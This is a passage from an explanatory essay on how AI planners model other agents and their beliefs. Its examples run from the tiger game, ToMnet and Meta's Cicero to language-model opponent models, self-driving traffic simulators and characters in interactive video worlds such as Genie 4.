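The other player is misled whenever the growl and the tiger are on different sides. The planner therefore estimates a 15% chance that the other player, like Sally, has a false belief.

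An ordinary POMDP can include the other player only as noise, with a fixed 80% chance of listening and a 10% chance of opening each door. In a three-step version of the game, the interactive planner listens once, hears a growl from the left and no door creaking, and calculates a 96.6% chance that the other player will listen next. Better predictions like this one let it earn more points.

The planner can use simpler models too. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call a model "subintentional" if it predicts actions without any reasoning, as fictitious play does. An "intentional" model treats the agent as having beliefs and preferences and choosing rationally. To predict what an intentional agent will do, the planner has to solve that agent's planning problem. Such an agent has four of the five features of richness, the same as the opponents in poker search. Unlike ReBeL's opponents, it can also be wrong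 about how the planner will behave.

An intentional model can contain a model of the planner, which can contain another model of the other agent, and so on. With ten candidate models at each level, the planner has about ten planning problems to solve at depth one, 100 at depth two and 1,000 at depth three. Unlimited nesting is impossible to compute exactly, so the designer has to limit the depth, and the planner may then fail to predict an opponent who reasons one level deeper. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces some of the computation by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level. The method doesn't reduce the number of possible plans, which also grows very quickly.

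### Working backwards from actions to goals

The tiger game assumes that the planner knows what the other player wants. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe how an observer could work this out. The observer starts with several possible goals and asks how likely a sensible agent with each goal would be to act as this one did. Bayes' rule turns the answers into probabilities:

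P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The model allows for some carelessness by having an agent choose each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *β* × value. A higher *β* makes the agent more consistent.

Suppose a colleague leaves the office at lunchtime. Going by past days, there is a 70% chance that she is heading for the café and a 30% chance that she is heading for the bus stop. She turns left. That is the quicker way to the bus stop by one minute and the slower way to the café by one minute. If *β* is 2 per minute, somebody going to the bus stop turns left 88% of the time, and somebody going to the café does so 12% of the time. The probability that she is going to the bus stop is now

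(0.88 × 0.3) ÷ (0.88 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.7) = 0.264 ÷ 0.348 = 76%.

If she were more erratic, with a *β* of 0.5, the same turn would raise it only to 41%.

Baker and colleagues compared this kind of reasoning with people's judgements. In their first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through simple mazes containing three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. The model that best fitted their ratings allowed the dot's goal to change along the way. If the dot moved past a gap in the wall without taking the short cut it offered to one goal, people rated that goal as less likely, as the model predicts.

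The imagined agent in this model does deliberate, since the observer calculates the best route to each goal. But Baker and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that the agent can see the whole maze, so its beliefs always match reality. This version would predict that Sally looks in the box. They also sketched a more general version in which the agent's beliefs depend on what it has been able to see.

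### Learning to predict mistaken agents

Inverse planning needs a designer to specify how rational agents behave. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, to learn this from the behaviour of many agents. One part of ToMnet summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes as its "character". Another part summarises the current episode as a "mental state". A third part uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

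The false-belief experiment used small mazes and agents that were also neural networks. Each agent preferred one of four coloured objects but had to reach a star before collecting that object. An agent could see only two squares in each direction. When it stepped on the star, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would swap places. If the agent saw the swap, it usually changed course; otherwise, it headed for where it had last seen its favourite object.

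ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including every swap, but it predicted that agents would mostly ignore swaps outside their view. This held even for agents it had never trained on. Its predictions differed less sharply between swaps inside and outside the agents' view than the agents' actual behavior did, because it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect. A version trained without any swaps made similar predictions.

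A network could produce this result without representing beliefs, by using a simple rule such as "an agent's next move depends mostly on what is near it". But when the agents had different fields of view, ToMnet also inferred from their past behaviour roughly how far each one could see. That requires information about each agent, not just a single rule about distance.

ToMnet had so far predicted only behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues next gave the agents an extra output, trained it to report the agents' beliefs about where each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. The reports came from the same internal state as the agents' actions but did not influence those actions.

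*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) repeats a criticism by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. ToMnet also only observed other agents, and its designers left it to later work to put such a network inside an agent that has to act among others.

### Cicero's predicted players

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. It had to predict people and negotiate with them. Each turn, players negotiate in private pairs, then reveal their orders simultaneously, and they are free to break their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two main parts, a planner and a language model.

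The planner starts with a network that imitates human players. Given the board, the recent moves and the conversation so far, this network estimates how likely a person would be to give each possible set of orders. The planner then adjusts the estimates on the assumption that players also want to do well:

new probability ∝ imitation probability × *e*^(value ÷ *λ*)

A large *λ* keeps the prediction close to human habits, while a small one moves it towards the highest-value orders. The value of one player's orders depends on everyone else's, so the planner repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

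Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet, and the imitation network gives an 80% chance that it will and a 20% chance that it will attack. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to England and *λ* is 0.1, the attack gets a weight of 0.2 × *e*, or 0.54, against 0.8 for withdrawing, so its probability rises to about 40%. At a *λ* of 0.05, it would be 65%. Cicero therefore gives a promise less weight when the sender would gain by breaking it, without explicitly predicting during play whether the message is a lie.

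Cicero's predictions also take into account what each player has been told. It predicts England's moves from its own conversation with England, leaving out what it has discussed with Germany. If Cicero and Germany are secretly planning to attack England, the predicted England, like Sally, lacks that information and doesn't prepare for the attack.

Once Cicero has predictions for all six opponents, it chooses the orders that do best against those predictions. It then bases its messages on intents, which Bakhtin and colleagues define as planned actions for the two players in a conversation. An intent combines the orders Cicero currently plans to give with the orders that would help Cicero most among those the other player is reasonably likely to give. A language model trained on human games turns the intent into a message, and a series of filters removes messages that are nonsensical, contradict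 the plan or reveal too much. Cicero recalculates its intents whenever it sends or receives a message.

In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end its fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw and moves its own fleet back. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, and attacks first. If England agrees but asks France to leave two territories undefended, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

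Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. No in-game message suggested that an opponent thought Cicero was a machine.

Cicero's predicted players are more limited than this success might suggest. Cicero considers how a message will affect the current turn's orders, but not how conversations might change a relationship over the whole game. It may predict that a player it has betrayed is more likely to attack, because its imitation network takes recent moves and messages into account, but it doesn't keep a separate record of a grudge. The predicted players have a state, react to Cicero and weigh their options. They also have a limited form of belief, if being unaware of a secret plan counts as one.

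### Hypotheses in words

General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without Cicero's specialised training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that one such model, Kimi-K2, played aggressively against weaker opponents and cautiously against stronger ones, and suggests that it was modelling them. This is weak evidence, since a losing player may become cautious without thinking about the opponent.

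A more explicit approach has the language model write down theories about the other players and then check them. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Hypothetical Minds*. Their agent writes a hypothesis about each player's strategy, such as "always defects", and uses it to predict what that player will do next. After each prediction, the hypothesis's running value *V* changes by 0.3 × (*r* − *V*), where *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong.

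If a hypothesis starts with a value of 0 and makes four correct predictions in a row, its value rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. Once the value reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. A wrong prediction after those four would lower the value to 0.23, and the agent would start looking for a better explanation. The agent also shows its most successful hypotheses so far to GPT-4 for GPT-4 to improve on.

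Cross and colleagues tested the agent in Melting Pot. In a two-player game based on rock-paper-scissors, it scored higher than every rival method against all nine types of opponent. Its rewards were around zero or negative while it was gathering information and rose sharply once it had found a reliable hypothesis. Versions that didn't check or refine their hypotheses were less consistent. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a conventionally trained system did best overall. Cross and colleagues point out that fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat can do well there without identifying the opponent.

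Two systems give the opponent model a stricter form. *SOM* (2026) has the language model build a causal model of how the opponent makes decisions before making any predictions. In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a short list of playing styles, such as "bluffer" or "honest" in the game Liar's Dice, and track the probability of each. They found that when a language model reasons freely about an opponent, its estimate for the same move in the same situation can range from 10% to 90%.

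SAGE also gives the language model a near-unbeatable strategy to start from, along with hypotheses about what it overlooked in similar past games. Against six common types of opponent, SAGE did better than Hypothetical Minds in Leduc poker, averaging 1.14 points a game compared with 0.82. It was slightly ahead in Liar's Dice and slightly behind in Goofspiel. A list of styles describes an opponent in much less detail than a written theory, but SAGE got similar results with far less text. Its starting strategy explains some of that performance, so the results don't compare the two kinds of opponent model alone. When Chen and colleagues added only the probabilities of styles to an ordinary language model, it improved in Leduc and Goofspiel but not in Liar's Dice.

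### Richer, or only easier to read

A belief variable makes an imagined agent richer only if the agent's predicted behaviour depends on it. An engineer can check this by changing the variable. In the last round of the tiger game, changing the other player's belief from 50% to 97% changes the predicted action from listening to opening a door. ToMnet predicts the belief report as a separate output, which an engineer could delete without changing the predicted actions. The report makes ToMnet easier to understand, but its action predictions already used whatever it had learned about the agents' limited sight.

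Language models are a harder case because what they write can influence what they do next. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows one model's written reasoning during a repeated game against an opponent who always cooperates. The model's estimate that it was facing such an opponent began to rise when it wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round. Removing that sentence changed its later predictions.

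*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested more directly whether writing down a belief helps. It used a version of hide-and-seek with two hiding places and simulated opponents whose beliefs could be read exactly. In one test, GPT-5.4 predicted the opponent's next move either directly or after estimating what the opponent expected it to do. The extra step didn't reliably improve its predictions, and its estimates of the opponent's belief were less accurate than always guessing 50%. In another test, GPT-5.4 received the opponent's true beliefs in place of its own estimates, and the share of decisions in which it chose the better option rose from 66.7% to 96.3%.

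GPT-5.4 could therefore use a belief well but had trouble inferring one, though newer models may be better at this. The second test covered only 54 decisions, and Xie and colleagues note that a simple rule could turn the true belief into a good choice. More accurate beliefs also don't always come with better play. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), language models identified their opponent's type less accurately when doing so took more steps of inference, but the quality of their actions didn't follow the same pattern.

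Even a belief that affects behaviour can contain very little. In the tiger game, the opponent's belief about the tiger is a single number, used only to decide when to open a door. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe the 100-point loss as the "pain" of meeting the tiger, but it is only a number, like the "regret" in the poker programs.

Explicit variables help anyone worried about mind crime. A designer can list everything that the tiger-game opponent contains, so it should be among the easiest models for a test like Yudkowsky's to clear. A written hypothesis doesn't offer the same assurance. Even when the description of a player is as short as "always defects", GPT-4 uses its entire network to predict what that player will do, and nothing restricts the network to what the description mentions.

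## Pedestrians and drivers in self-driving planners

A self-driving car has to predict what strangers will do, often with little information beyond how they have moved in the last few seconds. Over three decades, engineers have modelled these people first as particles, then as drivers with preferences, and now mostly through patterns learned from recorded traffic.

### Particles and reward-seekers

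In 1995 the physicists Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár proposed the social force model, in which a pedestrian moves like a particle. Walls and other people push the pedestrian away, more strongly at close range. Another force pulls the pedestrian back towards a preferred speed and direction:

acceleration = (preferred velocity − current velocity) ÷ adjustment time

A pedestrian who has a preferred speed of 1.34 metres per second and an adjustment time of half a second, and who has slowed to 1 metre per second, accelerates at 0.68 metres per second squared. In simulated crowds, people walking in the same direction form lanes, as they do in real crowds, although the equations contain no rule about lanes.

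Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2016) gave the imagined driver a reward function, which their planner learns from examples of human driving using a version of the inverse planning described earlier. For each plan the car might follow, the planner works out which response would earn the human driver the most reward. When the researchers asked for a plan that would slow a human driver down, the car moved in front of the driver. When they wanted the human to cross a junction first, the car backed up slightly. To keep the calculation manageable, the planner assumes the human knows what the car will do over the next few moments.

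Drivers also differ in how much they care about each other. Wilko Schwarting and colleagues (2019) represented this with an angle from social psychology called social value orientation:

utility = cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × other driver's reward

Suppose a driver loses 2 points by letting another car merge, and that car gains 6. At an angle of 0°, the driver counts only their own loss and refuses. At 45°, both rewards have a weight of 0.71, so yielding scores 0.71 × (−2) + 0.71 × 6 = 2.8 and the driver lets the car in. The driver starts to yield at about 18°. The planner estimates each driver's angle from their behaviour, which reduced trajectory prediction errors by 25%.

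These imagined drivers have three of the five features of richness: they have a state, react to the car and choose between options. A single angle represents their entire attitude to other people.

### A prediction for each plan

Suppose a self-driving car wants to merge in front of another car. Merging is worth +6 if the other driver yields and −30 if not, and waiting is worth 0. If the planner uses a fixed 60% chance of yielding, merging is worth

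0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 30 = −8.4,

so the car waits. But if signalling first would raise the chance to 90%, signalling and then merging is worth

0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 30 = +2.4.

The planner can detect this only if its predictions depend on its own plan, as the corridor robot's did. Engineers call this kind of prediction conditional prediction. Ekaterina Tolstaya and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks that take a possible future path for the car and predict how other road users would move in response. The predictions also indicate which road users need the most attention. If a cyclist's predicted path is the same for every plan, the planner doesn't need to compute the cyclist's reactions.

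Predictions learned from recorded traffic can overstate how often merging makes another driver yield, because human drivers often merge after noticing that somebody is already slowing down for them. Suppose the other driver yields in 90% of recorded merges, but only 60% of drivers would yield to a car that merged regardless. The 90% figure describes the recordings correctly, but a planner that treats it as the effect of merging will value the manoeuvre at +2.4 when it is really worth −8.4. Giving the network the other driver's recent speed should help, since this shows whether that driver was already slowing down. But each recording still shows only what happened after the action a driver chose, not what would have happened after a different one.

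### Simulated traffic

Developers also train and test planners in simulated traffic, where the other drivers have to react. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying a recorded drive to stepping into a video, because the surrounding traffic doesn't respond to what the car does. If the car brakes earlier than it did in the recording, a replayed car behind may drive through it.

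Waymo's *Sim Agents* is a public test of simulated road users. Given one second of recorded movement, a program must generate 32 possible futures, each eight seconds long, for the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in the scene. A scene can contain up to 128 of these road users, according to *ECoSim* (2026), so the 32 futures can include 4,096 imagined road users in total. Each is a box of fixed size with a position and a heading. At every step, the boxes can respond to what the self-driving car has done so far. The rules require separate models for the car and for everyone else, so that developers could test a new version of the car in the same traffic.

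The test scores the 32 futures against what really happened. If 24 of them give a driver roughly the right speed at some moment, the score for speed at that moment is about 0.75. The total combines scores for speed, acceleration, turning, distance to other objects, collisions, position on the road and obedience to traffic lights. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1. If real drivers brake half the time in some situation, half of the simulated drivers should brake too, so only half will match the recorded driver.

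The best simulators now have almost the same score. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports 0.7865 for its own simulator and 0.7864 for the closest rival. Most of the leading simulators learn by imitating recorded traffic, sometimes with further training by reward. Several predict short pieces of movement much as a language model predicts words. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a simulator that lets engineers adjust how the drivers behave, but it scores only 0.7145.

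Drivers that learn mainly from rewards can also produce simulated traffic that resembles recorded traffic fairly well. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested drivers that learned by sharing the road with copies of themselves. They scored 0.68 for resemblance to the recordings, losing most on the measures of speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object. Adding a small amount of human data to their training raised the score to 0.725. A model that had imitated 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, but it crashed more often and completed fewer of its tasks. A high score therefore doesn't show that each driver is good at driving.

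Other simulators generate what the car's sensors would detect. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose video world model from Google DeepMind, to produce camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Engineers can use this Waymo World Model to change the weather with a written instruction, place other road users in the scene or alter their behaviour. They can also check whether a car that yielded in a recorded drive could safely have gone ahead. This check is reliable only if the generated drivers react realistically. Waymo's announcement shows many examples but does not measure how realistic the reactions are.

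Waymo uses these simulations to prepare its cars for similar situations on the road. Like Dreamer's imagined monsters, the imagined road users appear mainly during training.

### Sixteen agents and a video

Two papers from November 2026 try to make the traffic in such videos react properly. One of them, *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), builds on Nvidia's video model Cosmos3. Cosmos3 can generate a video that matches a planned path for the car, but its training doesn't directly check whether the other drivers respond sensibly to that path.

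ReactDrive predicts other agents' responses before it generates the video. It receives 1.3 seconds of footage and a path for the car over the next 4.8 seconds. For each of up to 16 nearby agents, it then predicts a position and a velocity, which take two numbers each, and a validity flag, which marks whether the agent has a usable position at that moment. For each frame, ReactDrive multiplies the position and velocity numbers by the estimated probability that they are valid and combines the resulting 64 values into a single token, which guides the video generator. In training, it compares the predicted positions and velocities with those of the real agents, so it doesn't have to learn reactions from pixels alone.

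Wang and colleagues first tested whether vehicles in the generated videos moved like those in the recordings when the self-driving car followed its original path. Compared with Cosmos3, ReactDrive cut the average displacement error by 9.6% on Waymo's data and by 25.5% on the nuPlan dataset. When the researchers removed the part of ReactDrive that predicts the agents, the error on Waymo's data rose to the Cosmos3 level. Standard measures of picture quality hardly changed, so they are poor evidence of whether the vehicles move realistically.

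Recordings can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had taken a different path, so Wang and colleagues asked 34 people to compare pairs of videos without knowing which system had made them. In 96.0% of 623 comparisons, they preferred ReactDrive for how other road users responded to the car. This figure pools five rival systems, some of which produced visibly distorted vehicles, so it doesn't show how often people preferred ReactDrive to Cosmos3. Adding 500 ReactDrive videos to a planner's training data raised its score on a standard driving test from 83.8 to 85.1, while adding Cosmos3 videos left it at 83.8.

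Like tit-for-tat, ReactDrive's agents have a state and react to the planner. Realistic reactions can therefore come from very small models of agents, at least over five seconds of traffic. But the network that calculates the 64 numbers is much larger, and the video generator also has direct access to the original footage. Engineers specified only the small description, and the network may represent more about a driver elsewhere.

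The design has two limitations. ReactDrive makes one prediction of the agents' movements for each plan, so in the merging example the other driver would either yield or not. To get a 90% chance of yielding, a planner would need a model that can produce both outcomes. The prediction also uses the car's whole future path, so an imagined driver could start braking before there was anything to react to. Sadigh's model similarly assumes that the human knows the car's plan. In the Sim Agents test, by contrast, traffic depends only on what has already happened.

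### Driving styles and signal lights

The second paper uses a classification from a 2026 survey by An Xu and colleagues, which sorts driving simulators by what responds to the car:

- *Replay-constrained* models show a recorded drive from new viewpoints, but every vehicle, including the self-driving car, follows a prescribed path.
- *Ego-responsive* models let the self-driving car choose its own actions ("ego" is the field's word for the car under test). The other vehicles still follow prescribed paths.
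- *Traffic-reactive* models let the other vehicles respond too.

Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) developed a model of the third kind in *Making the World React Realistically*. A network summarises each vehicle's recent motion and assigns it to one of three driving styles. Each style has three small expert networks, and the system picks one to plan the vehicle's next movements. The experts first learn by imitating recorded drivers. They then train in a simulator with a self-driving planner that receives only the generated images, and earn rewards when the traffic's reactions match the range found in real recordings.

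This second stage corrects a problem with imitation. In the recordings, when vehicles changed speed around another vehicle, they slowed down in 46% of cases. The imitators slowed down in 66% of cases when they met the self-driving planner, which doesn't drive quite like the people they had learned from. Practice reduced that figure to 50%.

Hu and colleagues compared their traffic model with three other reactive models in 288 unusual scenarios. The other models tended to time reactions correctly but misjudge their strength. In World Engine, the best of the three, vehicles braked or accelerated about twice as hard as real ones, with a typical peak of 4.7 metres per second squared instead of 2.3. Overall, the new model's interactions differed from real ones by 85% less than World Engine's did. Its vehicles still collided in 9.7% of cases, while the boxes around real vehicles overlapped in 3.5%.

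The vehicles also have working signal lights. The brake lights come on when a vehicle plans to slow down sharply, and the indicator starts to blink before a lane change becomes visible, so the self-driving planner can respond to what another vehicle is about to do. Adding the lights moved the car's path by more than 10 centimetres in 24.3% of scenarios with one planner and 21.5% with another. The lights changed the first planner's camera images in only 36% of scenarios, and its path changed in two thirds of those, by an average of 77 centimetres.

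Hu and colleagues describe the lights as showing each vehicle's intentions. Here, an intention is a short list of planned movements, which simple rules convert into a light signal. The vehicles signal only what they plan to do, although errors in drawing the lights sometimes make the signal wrong. A human driver may also signal to ask for a gap, or forget to cancel the indicator after a turn.

### What a moving box leaves out

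A box with a velocity doesn't show whether the driver has noticed the self-driving car. In the merging example, suppose nine drivers in ten are paying attention and yield to a signal 98% of the time, while the tenth is looking at a phone and yields 18% of the time. The average is still 90%, so merging is still worth +2.4 on average, but it is worth about +5.3 with an attentive driver and −23.5 with a distracted one. With one extra bit recording whether the driver is attentive, a planner would merge only with attentive drivers and gain an average of about 4.8 points per attempt, twice as much.

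Boxes also omit the surroundings that explain why people act as they do. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues give the example of a driver who slows near a blind junction. A simulator that receives only boxes and road lines can copy the slowing but has no information about what blocked the view. AutoWorld therefore also uses the car's lidar readings to predict which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. In scenes where much of the traffic was hidden from the car, its simulated collision rate was 14.6%, compared with 58.0% for a similar simulator without lidar and 42.7% for one that received lidar readings but didn't predict future ones.

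The lidar on the self-driving car measures the scene from that car's position, and AutoWorld has no separate record of what each driver can see. It may learn from the data that people rarely react to a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, as ToMnet learned that its agents ignored distant swaps, but nothing in the design prevents a simulated driver from reacting to that cyclist.

Researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology are adding perception and uncertainty to models of individual drivers. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who can't measure another car's position or speed directly. The driver estimates them from how large the car looks and how fast its image grows, and can't detect very slow growth. In one simulated run at 15 metres per second, the driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive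 that the car ahead was braking.

The simulated driver imagines several possible paths for the other car, initially favouring those that follow the rules of the road. If the other car swerves into the wrong lane, the driver stops assuming that it will obey the rules. A running total called surprise grows as the current plan looks worse, and the driver makes a new plan when the total reaches a threshold. Moving a foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 seconds. Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third without changing the settings.

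An earlier model, in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), simulates a distracted driver who has a second task that requires looking away from the road. While the driver looks away, uncertainty about the car's position in the lane grows until looking back is worth interrupting the second task. The test used a straight road with no other traffic, so it doesn't show how such a driver would respond to someone trying to merge.

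Waymo (2026) uses the newer model, which it calls the Reference Driver, as a standard for its cars. It puts the model, which represents a careful, competent driver, in a dangerous situation and compares the car's response with what such a driver might have done. Waymo does not describe its cars as running a copy of the model for each driver they meet. It says researchers could extend the model to behaviour other than avoiding collisions, including interactions between road users.

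The Reference Driver has four of the five features: it has a state, reacts, holds beliefs that can be wrong and compares possible plans. In Schumann and colleagues' tests, the other car it imagined had only one feature, the same as the constant-velocity pedestrian, because the driver assumed that the imagined car wouldn't react to anything the driver did.

The driver's surprise comes closer to the fifth feature than the poker programs' "regret" does. It measures how badly the driver's situation fits the driver's preferences, such as avoiding a crash, and it builds up over time. Arkady Zgonnikov, one of the researchers, describes it as the surprise "a driver feels during a conflict", but the model represents it only as a number.

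## Human characters in interactive video worlds

Interactive video worlds generate video continuously while a user steers it, so the user can ask for a busy railway station and then wander along the platform. Unlike most simulated drivers, which are boxes with a position and a heading, the people in these worlds have faces, clothes and voices, and the user can walk up to them.

### One frame after another

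An interactive video model predicts the next frame from recent frames and the user's latest input, then adds that frame to the recent ones and repeats the process. GameNGen, an early example, simulates a game this way. According to *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), many such models generate the images directly, without a separate and complete description of the world's physical state.

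In a conventional video game, programmers write rules that turn the state of the game into a character's next action. Most interactive video models have no such rules and no separate program for each character. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *WorldMind* that the characters' behaviour follows patterns learned from the training video. A shopkeeper might look up when a customer comes in because shopkeepers in the training video usually did.

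The past frames also have to serve as the model's memory. Oasis, a late-2024 imitation of Minecraft, generated each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024) noticed that looking straight up at the sky made the model lose the player's location and create a new world. A frame of plain sky contains no information about the ground below. Keeping more frames helps, but World Labs, which builds world models, points out that the model must then process more and more of them as the user explores.

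Google DeepMind's Genie models have extended this memory. Genie 2, from December 2024, could generate a world for up to 20 seconds and didn't respond in real time. Genie 3 responds in real time, and its scenes stay consistent for about a minute.

### Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes a real-time simulation with sound and natural human motion, steered by Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Users start a world from a description or a picture, then type instructions while it runs, for example to add a character or change the weather.

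One sample prompt on Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, describes a rural Japanese station in the 1980s with a dense crowd of passengers and a single inspector in a navy uniform. According to the page, characters "can speak directly with you". Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that their dialogue adapts as the scene changes.

For complex events, Genie 4 works with a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini divides the user's request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it, and changes the steps if the user intervenes. Another sample scene shows a magician standing beside a peacock in a box. If a user asked for the peacock to vanish, Gemini might plan for the magician to cover the box, wave his hand and lift the cover. Gemini would have made the plan that the magician appears to carry out, and that plan would cover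 the whole scene.

Gangwar says Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for at most two minutes, while Google DeepMind lists a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction on its page. Google DeepMind also warns there that objects can change or drift over time, and that accurate interaction among several independent agents is an unsolved research problem. A platform full of convincing passengers is therefore not evidence that Genie 4 models each passenger separately.

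### What a talking character consists of

Runway, a video-generation company, has disclosed more about how its characters work. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), published on 3 September, describes a model that generates 24 frames a second, with sound, from three kinds of information:

- a written description of the world and its characters, together with the first frame, both of which stay available throughout
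- the current camera movement and any actions that apply at that moment, written as text
- recent frames, with the oldest dropping out as new ones arrive

In one of Runway's examples, a woman in a green trench coat asks a street sweeper for directions. The written description gives him short dark hair, an orange high-visibility vest, a broom and a male voice. A timeline lists what each of them does and when. Speech is one of these actions, and the timeline includes the words to be spoken, such as the sweeper telling the woman to head straight down the street.

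The video model generates the sweeper's face, gestures and voice, but it doesn't have to determine where the street leads. It could generate the same line whether the sweeper is right, mistaken or lying. Runway says that for live conversation, the system may need an external program to keep track of the world and write the characters' dialogue. A language model is the obvious candidate for that program.

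Suppose the model keeps ten seconds of video, or 240 frames (Runway doesn't give the real figure). The woman follows the directions, gets lost and comes back a minute later to complain. The sweeper still has his orange vest because the model still has the written description, but none of the stored frames shows their first conversation. Some trace of that conversation might survive, since the model's stored calculations for recent frames drew on earlier frames. Runway says only that long-term memory is "imperfect".

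Visible consequences can last longer. If the woman had kicked over the sweeper's pile of leaves and the mess stayed in view, each new frame could copy it from the one before. A promise to meet again on Tuesday leaves nothing visible to copy, so the sweeper could remember it only if the external program recorded it and supplied it again when needed.

Genie 4 may divide the work in a similar way, but Google DeepMind has disclosed less about it:

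| Part of a character | GWM Worlds 2 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Face and movement | Video model | Video model |
| Voice | Same model | Same model |
| Choice of words | Text from a user, a script or an external program | Not disclosed; possibly Genie, Gemini or both |
| Plot | Text from the same sources | Gemini, for complex events |
| Memory | Written description, first frame and recent frames | Method not disclosed |

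Without an external program, the sweeper has two of the five features of richness. He reacts to what happens around him, and his written description counts as a state of his own under the same generous reading applied to Maia's player ratings.

### When the camera looks away

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested whether video models keep track of what happens to people, animals and objects that leave the frame. In one test, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, and it should be on the bed when the camera turns back.

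Lu and colleagues generated 9,600 videos with 23 models, not including Genie or GWM Worlds. They found that a character or object that left and came back tended to be in the same state as when it left. In other videos it vanished, reappeared somewhere unexpected or split into duplicates.

Only 2,073 of the videos, or 22%, showed enough to judge what had happened out of sight. Many models kept the subject in view. Kling v2.6, a commercial model that takes only written instructions, hid the subject and brought it back clearly enough to judge in just 3.3% of its videos. Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of the scene, did so in 73%.

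The researchers scored these videos by having another AI model answer yes-or-no questions about the outcome, then averaging the probabilities it gave to the right answers. Gen3C scored 0.64 for the state of returning subjects and 0.56 for events that stayed in view, although the two scores come from different sets of videos. Part of the problem may therefore be that the models have trouble depicting events even when the camera is pointing at them.

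Changes that happened in place were the hardest. Gen3C scored 0.71 when the event moved something to a new location and 0.56 when it changed something where it was, for example by folding it or tipping it over. This suggests that changes in a character's inner state may also be hard, since a person can become angry while staying still. But the test covered actions, poses and objects, not moods.

Good image quality doesn't guarantee good memory either. In *MemoBench* (2026), the model FantasyWorld produced better-looking video than LingBot-World but was much worse at recalling objects that had left the view. *WorldFoundry* (2026) notes that redrawing a familiar room correctly doesn't show that a model will keep a door open after the user has opened it.

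Training models directly on object permanence may help. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, built 1.5 million training examples about hidden and solid objects, and a model trained on them did better than others of its type. Other researchers store the facts outside the video model. *Oneira* (2026) keeps a table of objects and their states, which a coding agent and a simulation engine update before the video model draws the result. *Programmable World Model* (2026) keeps the facts in a small engine and uses the video model only to draw the pictures. If such a table recorded that the sweeper was annoyed, that entry could still be there after a walk round the block, but his annoyance would exist only in the table.

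### Testing a character's beliefs

A model can remember where an object is without representing what a character believes about it. For example, it could represent that the marble is in the box without representing Sally's belief that it is in the basket. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) describes a "belief probe" for video models, but "belief" there means the model's own estimate of what has happened to a hidden object.

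A tester could stage the Sally story in a video world and ask for Sally to come back and find her marble. If she went to the basket where she left it, the model might have represented her false belief, but it might also have copied a familiar scene from its training video. A better test would compare a version in which Sally is out of the room when Anne moves the marble with one in which she watches from the doorway. The tester would also have to switch off any language model directing the scene, because it could infer where Sally should look, and the video model would only have to draw her going there.

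### A boss that plans its attacks

Deng and colleagues built a character whose decisions are easier to examine. Their system, WorldMind, generates fights between a player and a "boss", a powerful enemy in a video game. One network estimates the boss's distance and angle from the player using recent frames. A log records which attacks the boss has used and when it can use each one again. A small language model, Gemma-4-E2B, receives this information as text and plans the boss's next few actions. The video model draws the first action, and the process repeats.

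To check whether the language model was reasoning about the attacks, Deng and colleagues replaced the attacks' names with neutral labels and swapped the descriptions of what they did. In one game, the model changed its choice in 83.5% of cases. In 69% of cases, it chose the label that now had the original attack's description.

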